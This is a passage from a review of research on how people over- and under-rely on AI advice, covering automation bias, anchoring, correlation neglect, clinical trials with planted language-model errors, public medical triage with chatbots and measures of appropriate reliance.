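| 2, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
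| 4, automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, automatic advice, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the versions without money, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In experiment 3 without money, the share of questions that people answered wrongly rose from 40 per cent without AI to 87 per cent with it. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right, so some participants accepted the model's answer in place of one they knew or could have worked out.

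Confidence, by contrast, rose with AI. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the average with AI was 73.5. Under the payment rule, answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. If we read the ratings as probabilities, participants with AI were right to answer given their confidence, but they badly overestimated their chance of being right. In experiment 3, participants with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

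The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and a person whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a uniform. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, the results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

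In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the machine's advice was right. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In one experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 solved them with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chat window got 71.0 per cent right when the model's answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted the model on just over half the puzzles, and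 when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how many people the model misled. Its wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some who followed the model would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If the chat window made no difference on puzzles where people ignored it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

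Shaw and Nave call their finding *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the problem. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. But the experiment recorded only people's answers, not how carefully they checked the AI's output, so the data would look the same whether someone copied the answer or read the model's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing.

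### Experts and a wrong number

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a routine task, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The figure matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that falls below this threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

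Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a break of at least two weeks, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers had trained the AI, a working detector, on one of the study's three image collections. It was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, largely because the other collections differed from its training data. On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. But in about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments, an expert moved from the correct side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate.

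The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But the AI did not necessarily cause all of these reversals, since an expert who says 24 per cent might say 26 per cent two weeks later without any advice.

An expert doesn't have to accept the AI's answer to end up wrong. Researchers measure how far advice moves a person with the *weight of advice*:

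ω = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. An ω of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. Suppose a sample contains 18 per cent tumour cells, a pathologist estimates 20 per cent and the AI estimates 40. If she splits the difference, ω is 0.5 and her final estimate is 30 per cent, which is above the threshold. She has given the AI's estimate no more weight than her own, but she still sends an unsuitable sample for sequencing. Psychologists call this pull towards a number that someone has just seen *anchoring*. In a statistical model of the pathology results, the AI's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice.

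### What leads people to go along

Checking takes effort, and skipping the check can be a reasonable bet. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance (2024)* describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In symbols, a person checks only if

*c* < *p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong and *L* is what a mistake would cost the person who decides. Suppose the phone call costs the clerk five minutes and she thinks that one in 50 flagged transfers is legitimate. She will call only if wrongly holding a payment costs her more than 250 minutes' worth of trouble. It costs the nurse a flat, but it may cost the clerk only an apology.

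The film experiments give some support to the idea that people accept wrong answers to save effort. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and got more answers right. But saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because the easiest response was to leave the box blank, and most participants instead requested an answer and typed it in. Shaw and Nave also found that wrong advice still lowered people's accuracy when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each puzzle.

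People may also think the machine knows better. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each standard-deviation increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. But people also follow machines they don't rate highly. The students in the flight simulator thought their aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they all remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. They had no reason to prefer the aid to the gauges, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

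A third explanation is that people who have a reliable aid for one task turn their attention to others, as Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review. If the aid nearly always announces a gauge in the red zone, people gain little by watching the gauges, so they miss events it fails to announce. This fits the students' errors of omission well, but it fits their tracking results less well. Students with the aid should have had more attention for the joystick, yet they tracked the target no better than students without it and reported putting in just as much effort.

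Someone who accepts a machine's wrong answer may never have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have taken it in and discounted it because the machine disagreed. All three lead to the same wrong button press, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments that found automation bias even when people had only one task, perhaps because the output was hard to verify.

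Finally, people may feel less responsible for an outcome when they share the work with an aid, as they might with a colleague. If so, adding a person might not help, because each can leave the checking to the other or to the machine. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced only the errors of commission. A plausible reason is that trained people can question an instruction on the screen, but the training doesn't tell them when to look for an unannounced problem.

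The evidence that a sense of responsibility helps is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may tend to do both. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment in which holding people accountable for accuracy did reduce errors of commission.

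### Counting the same evidence twice

In the explanations so far, people check too little or trust too much. Even a careful doctor who understands how accurate the AI is can make a different mistake. She may treat its agreement with her as new evidence, although it used the same evidence she did.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A patient's blood test comes back positive, and a positive result is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance. An AI given the same result also reports 50 per cent. If the doctor treats this as independent evidence of the disease, she multiplies by nine again to get 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The AI's figure was correct, but seeing it made her far too confident. If the AI had instead found equally strong evidence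 in a scan she had not seen, 90 per cent would have been right. She needs to know what evidence the AI used, which the figure alone doesn't show.

Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes an AI's help harmful. They define the value *v* of some information as how much it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it in the best possible way. With *H* for what the human knows and *A* for the AI's signal, the most that the AI can add is

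*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

and the benefit that people get in practice is *v*(*A* | *H*) minus a penalty for combining the two badly. In the blood-test example, the AI adds nothing that the doctor doesn't know, so the first term is zero and any penalty leaves her worse off. Someone who reasoned perfectly could never lose by seeing more information, since they could ignore it.

Whether AI help improves decisions depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. Even people who ignore this overlap gain from the AI when it is low. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one makes them better. When the overlap is high, the model implies that either the person or the AI should decide alone, the person if the AI is weak and the AI if it is strong. An accurate AI can therefore be a poor adviser because its users already have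 most of its information.

This result is mathematical and applies only to the extent that people neglect the overlap. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues found that radiologists working with AI predictions neglected it. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, an opposite error that can partly cancel the first. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust (2026)* concludes that where AI help would lower accuracy, some under-trust protects people. In the blood-test example, a doctor who distrusted the AI would stay closer to the correct 50 per cent.

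Correlation neglect also helps explain why people can still accept a wrong answer after getting a second opinion. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a mistaken diagnosis. If the same misleading shadow on the scan led both to that diagnosis, their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be right.

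### What researchers still dispute

In some experiments people rely on a machine more when time is short, as one might expect, but in others, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, they rely on it less. In the pathology experiment, a time limit pulled the experts' estimates closer to the AI's, and their errors were larger, but wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often. An experiment that counted only reversals would have found no effect of time pressure, so the conflicting results may come partly from differences in what researchers measure.

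The findings on experience conflict too. Pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI, and other studies have found that less experienced doctors change their diagnoses more readily when a computer gives a different one. But Mosier's research group found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. These results may be compatible if experienced pathologists are confident enough in their own estimates to reject a wrong one, while experienced pilots stop checking automation because they have seen it work for thousands of hours. No experiment here tests that explanation directly.

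Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors and therefore about how to fix them. An employer who hears that staff rely too much on an alert system will probably order training, which does little for a person who looked at the screen but failed to take in the reading. The term "cognitive surrender" has the same weakness, since it describes a state of mind that researchers infer from participants' answers.

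These studies also do not establish that people usually trust machines too much. In several of them, the researchers chose or arranged the failures, and *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)* cites a systematic review that found people more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

### Why the system's aims make no difference

None of these explanations refers to the system's goals. Whether the clerk makes her phone call depends on the effort of calling, how likely she thinks an error is, and how bad an error would be for her. How much an estimate sways a pathologist depends on the number she sees and her own number. A doctor counts evidence twice because she doesn't know what the AI's figure is based on. A machine's goals could change which outputs people see, but once an output is on the screen, those goals don't further affect whether people accept it.

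People in these experiments accepted wrong advice from every system, though the systems erred for very different reasons. The flight aid failed on events that the experimenters had chosen in advance. The pathology detector failed because the images differed from its training data. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to puzzles because hidden instructions told it to, so it is the only one that could arguably have been aiming at the error. Because the tasks also differed, the rates can't show whether people resist wrong advice from one source better than another.

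The film experiments come closest to separating the effect of a machine's answer from any goals the machine might have. In four of the five, no model was running when participants asked for advice. The survey software showed them a stored sentence, which could not have had a goal. In experiment 1b, the share of questions people declined to answer still fell from 44 to 3 per cent, at least as large a drop as with the live model.

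People's beliefs about a system's aims may well affect whether they accept its answer. A clerk who suspected that someone had designed the fraud score to mislead her would think an error more likely and have more reason to phone the nurse. But that depends on her suspicion, which could be mistaken, and she would have the same reason to call if she suspected that the account dates were wrong.

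## What happens when doctors and patients take advice from language models?

Participants in the film experiments could lose at most 60 cents by believing a chatbot. Doctors and patients ask the same kind of system about chest pain and sudden headaches, and two randomised trials show different ways this can go wrong. In the first, doctors received advice that contained mistakes. In the second, members of the public consulted models that could nearly always name a relevant illness, yet most participants failed to name one themselves.

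### Doctors and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his team ran the first trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources or ignore them. Half the physicians, chosen at random, were given the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

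Three doctors then marked the answers without knowing who had written them or which advice the writer had seen. They gave credit for the list of possible illnesses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. As a secondary outcome, the researchers counted how often a physician's first-choice diagnosis was right.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
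|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on the statistical adjustment. Averages over all six cases probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered the score of a doctor who read it. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the model, so the fall among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. Both estimates are rough, and part of the gap might have come from the other three cases if doctors who caught a planted error stopped trusting the sound advice.

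The course clearly did not make the physicians immune. We don't know whether it helped them at all, because there was no untrained group to compare them with.

The study also had no group without the model, which matters more. Wrong advice could have caused the gap by lowering one group's scores, or correct advice could have caused it by raising the other's. An earlier trial supports the first explanation. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used a similar marking scheme to compare physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 without, a difference that could easily be chance. If correct advice raises scores by only 2 points, wrong advice caused most of Qazi's 14-point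 gap. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that models help more when doctors have had AI training, as the doctors in Qazi's study had.

A third experiment avoided this uncertainty by asking each doctor twice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

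In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave the wrong one. The doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the doctor judged that at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where the doctor saw no support. Chanda and colleagues write that the citations "created" this difference, but their design can't show that, because the doctors rated the sources themselves. A doctor already partly persuaded by the wrong answer would be more likely to find support for it. To test the effect of citations, researchers would have to choose at random which answers included them.

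The published counts imply that the system Chanda's doctors used was right on 87.5 per cent of the questions, so they would have scored even higher by copying it every time. Qazi's physicians faced errors in half their cases. Qazi's trial therefore provides some evidence about the harm a wrong recommendation does, but very little about whether doctors are better off with a language model overall.

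*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in a working clinic where some specialists saw patients with help from a chatbot. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of specialists without it did little better than chance. The paper takes this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content, which seems fair for the clinic as a whole. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the comparison does not identify the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

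### Is this a bias about machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the name Qazi's team gave its result. They argue that the gap shows the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning, not a bias specific to machine advice. A physician who read the same mistake in a colleague's referral letter might have been misled just as badly. The trial does not rule this out, because both groups took advice from the same source and only its quality differed.

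The missing control is a group that reads the same wrong recommendations, word for word, and believes that a colleague wrote them. Another group would need the correct recommendations under the colleague's name, since people may also gain more from right advice when they trust its source. If *R* is the average score after right advice and *W* the average after wrong advice, the part of the effect that belongs to machines is

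(*R*_AI − *W*_AI) − (*R*_colleague − *W*_colleague)

Suppose that physicians score 85 with correct advice and 71 with wrong advice when it is labelled as AI, and 84 and 72 when the same advice is labelled as a colleague's. The gaps are 14 and 12 points, so only 2 points are specific to AI, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are essentially right. If the colleague's wrong advice had lowered scores only to 80, 10 of the 14 points would be specific to AI. The researchers would have to give both sources the same track record, because otherwise physicians might reasonably follow one more closely because it is usually right. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each gap comes from wrong advice lowering scores rather than correct advice raising them.

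The same question applies to a much larger effect in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures too compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they alone don't show how the radiologists would have responded to suggestions from a senior radiologist. The review adds that none of the studies it identified had directly tested the worry that fluent, assured text makes people more likely to accept an error.

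The existence claim holds whether or not people believe machines more readily than books or colleagues. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, an ordinary willingness to use information is enough for this kind of harm, without any special trust in computers. Their objection matters more for remedies, because training doctors about AI in particular makes less sense if a wrong sentence misleads them wherever they read it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a warning system, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it kept the planted errors in both groups and had no human adviser.

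There are better reasons to be cautious about using the Qazi trial as proof of harm. Its patients were hypothetical, and people deliberately inserted the errors into the model's output. The trial supports only one step toward harm, from a wrong output to a worse diagnosis, and it can't show how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes on its own.

### Patients who didn't get the right answer

In the Goh trial, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who used conventional resources. Physicians with access to the model scored only 2 points higher than that same group, so they evidently could have gained much more from it than they did.

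Members of the public lost even more, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026). The study gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom up to two of ten medical scenarios each, written in the second person as something happening to them at home. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action (self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

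The study randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later searched the participants' chats for any relevant condition that a model had mentioned.

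| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one when chatting with a participant | Chooses the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, whichever model they used. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that the control group did so in 47 per cent. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

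The middle column of the table shows roughly where correct answers were lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time alone and about 69 per cent of the time in conversation, a loss of 26 points before the participant had anything to judge. There was a further drop of at least 34 points between the chat and the participant's final answer, so the larger loss came after the model had already named a relevant condition.

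To see how the first loss came about, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and nine never did. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which invited a narrow reply. One participant held back information to test the model's suggestions against it.

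Doctors are trained to deal with patients who leave things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based only on the referral letter and interview matched the one doctors finally accepted in 66 cases. In an exam question, someone has already done that interview and written down the findings that matter. A high exam score therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles the interview, which is where Bean's participants first had trouble.

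Information was also lost in the other direction, from the models to the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 per cent were right, so they chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. They listed 1.33 conditions on average, although the question asked for all the relevant ones and wrong answers carried no penalty. Copying down every condition the model mentioned would have roughly doubled a participant's score.

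Some of the replies were confusing. Two models gave correct answers at first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model advised a person in Britain to call a partial American phone number and then Australia's emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. At least two participants seem to have judged the replies by their tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

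Whether the chatbots did harm depends on the comparison, as it did for the nurse and her bank. Participants who used a chatbot understood less about what might be wrong than those who used their usual sources, but chose the right course of action about as often. That choice decides whether a patient reaches hospital, and on that measure Bean's trial shows more clearly that the chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. The missed benefit was also smaller for choosing a course of action than for understanding what might be wrong, because the models alone picked the right course only 56.3 per cent of the time. An individual can still be worse off when the average is unchanged. For example, a person with a bleed around the brain might lie down in a dark room after using a chatbot, when they would have gone to hospital after reading the NHS website.

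### What newer models change

Bean's participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, well over a year before the results came out, and all three models have since been superseded. The University of Oxford's announcement (2026) nevertheless includes the present-tense verdict that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Bean and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether real users will benefit or the gap between model and user will widen.

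Tests of newer models give conflicting results on the quality of their advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's health chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes an asthma scenario in which the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still recommended waiting. The chatbot was also more likely to suggest less urgent care when the patient, or a friend or relative in the scenario, played down the symptoms.

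Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, reply that this test resembled an exam because it made the chatbot choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They ran 17 scenarios through five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and triage accuracy was 6.4 points higher when the messages read like something a patient would type. Other results also depend on the task. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that current chatbots rarely miss a psychiatric emergency if the message contains enough information, though they often overstate the urgency of milder cases. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and found no overall improvement from older to newer ones. The best, o1-mini,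 reached 78 per cent.

In these four tests, nobody had to act on the advice. Bean and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such tests can replace tests with people. When they repeated their own trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human ones. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios from the people. Exam questions were no better a guide to how people did. On some topics, a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it succeeded.

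The best evidence from real patients concerns the first of the two losses. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put a Google chatbot into the Fitbit app, where 13,917 people described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, users said whatever they liked to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in the other four, the chatbot asked about the symptoms before listing possible diagnoses. The researchers compared these lists with diagnoses that participants later reported receiving from a health professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the one in which users led. The choice of questions seems to matter little, because a fixed list from medical training and questions chosen by the model did about equally well.

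A more inquisitive chatbot would probably have helped many of Bean's participants. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations and found that users gave incomplete context and asked leading questions, which can make a chatbot more likely to agree. But by Bean's own counts, more than half of the fall in the trial came after a right answer was already in the chat, so Breda and colleagues go too far when they attribute the fall largely to what users failed to tell the models. The Fitbit experiment scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users decided, so it can't show whether an interview would prevent that later loss. The list could also contain up to five diagnoses and count as accurate if one was right, so the user would still have to work out which one it was.

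Qazi's physicians believed wrong answers, and a more accurate model would give doctors like them fewer of those. Greater accuracy helps less when people never get the right answer or don't use it. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2 per cent of the time on its own, but the people who consulted it named one in about a third of cases at best. If one of them had really been ill, and had stayed at home when using a website would have led them to go to hospital, they could have been seriously harmed without reading anything false.

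## Is relying on a machine a mistake, and do people not also ignore it?

Many people in Bean's trial had a relevant diagnosis on the screen and did not use it. Psychologists call rejecting or discounting a correct output *under-reliance*. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, or giving an output more weight than its accuracy deserves. Research on automation bias concentrates on over-reliance, so on its own it can give a one-sided picture of how people treat machines. It can also make sensible behaviour look foolish, because someone who follows a good adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice.

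### People who turn the machine down

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the tendency to reject machines *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In several of their experiments, people and a statistical model each used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later predictions or on a person's. Those who had first seen the model's results chose it less often, even when those results were better than the human forecaster's. In a follow-up, the researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

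Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

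These findings are compatible. Logg's participants knew little about the advice except its label, while Dietvorst's became averse to the model after watching it make mistakes. People may expect a lot from a machine until they see it fail, and then forgive it less readily than they would a person.

Sometimes a person is right to reject the machine. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had not been certain. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high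 clouds set off the alarm.

Petrov's story can't show that people generally judge better than machines, since an officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night. His reasons are better evidence of good judgment than the outcome, because they would have supported believing the warning if the screen had shown hundreds of launches and radar had confirmed them. The incident also bears on the catastrophe claim. Petrov didn't believe the warning, but a system with no goals had produced an output that could have contributed to a nuclear war, though only if people believed it.

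### Counting both kinds of error

A fair test of reliance has to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed such a test in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). A person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. The test counts only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

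Suppose a clerk sorts 100 transfers into fraudulent and legitimate, before and after seeing a program's verdict. She and the program agree at first on 60. The other 40 divide into four outcomes:

| | She switches to the program's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, clerk wrong at first (30 cases) | 12: correct AI reliance | 18: under-reliance |
| Program wrong, clerk right at first (10 cases) | 2: over-reliance | 8: correct self-reliance |

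Schemmer and colleagues build one ratio from each row:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases where the AI was right and the person at first wrong = 12/30 = 40%

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong = 8/10 = 80%

A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both measures. This clerk made 20 mistakes in the 40 disagreements, 18 of them by ignoring the program. If she had followed it every time, she would have made only 10. A manager who counted only over-reliance would find two mistakes and might tell her to be more sceptical, which would probably make her results worse.

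The ratios also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. She switched in 40 per cent of cases when the program was right and in 20 per cent when it was wrong. If she had switched at random, the two rates would have been about the same.

That is almost what Schemmer and colleagues found when they asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who got the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent. The researchers interpret the first figure as severe under-reliance and the second as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. A relative self-reliance of 71.9 per cent means that they switched to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they switched to right advice.

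"Severe under-reliance" is also a harsh description of what the participants did. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its verdicts were wrong. The participants were right about 55 per cent of the time on their own, so always following the AI would have lowered their scores. Rejecting most of its verdicts was a sensible policy, but each correct verdict they rejected still counts as an error.

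Explanations might help people choose which advice to follow, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9 per cent and relative self-reliance barely changed, though the rise was only borderline significant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance overall, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

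The choice of measure affects which error researchers find. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Some studies also count people as over-relying when they start with the same wrong answer as the AI and keep it, a case Schemmer's method leaves out. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople, so they are a poor guide to how often professionals make either error.

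### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that readers can compare tasks scored in different ways.

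On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show the pattern. The AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
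|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people with AI got 14 more right in every 100 than people alone. They would have got another 4 right by copying the AI, so rejecting its advice did more harm than good. On balance they relied on it too little, though they must also have followed some wrong verdicts. On the birds, departing from the AI's advice added 17 correct answers per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer's team fits this, since its participants were little better than chance both at the task and at choosing which advice to accept.

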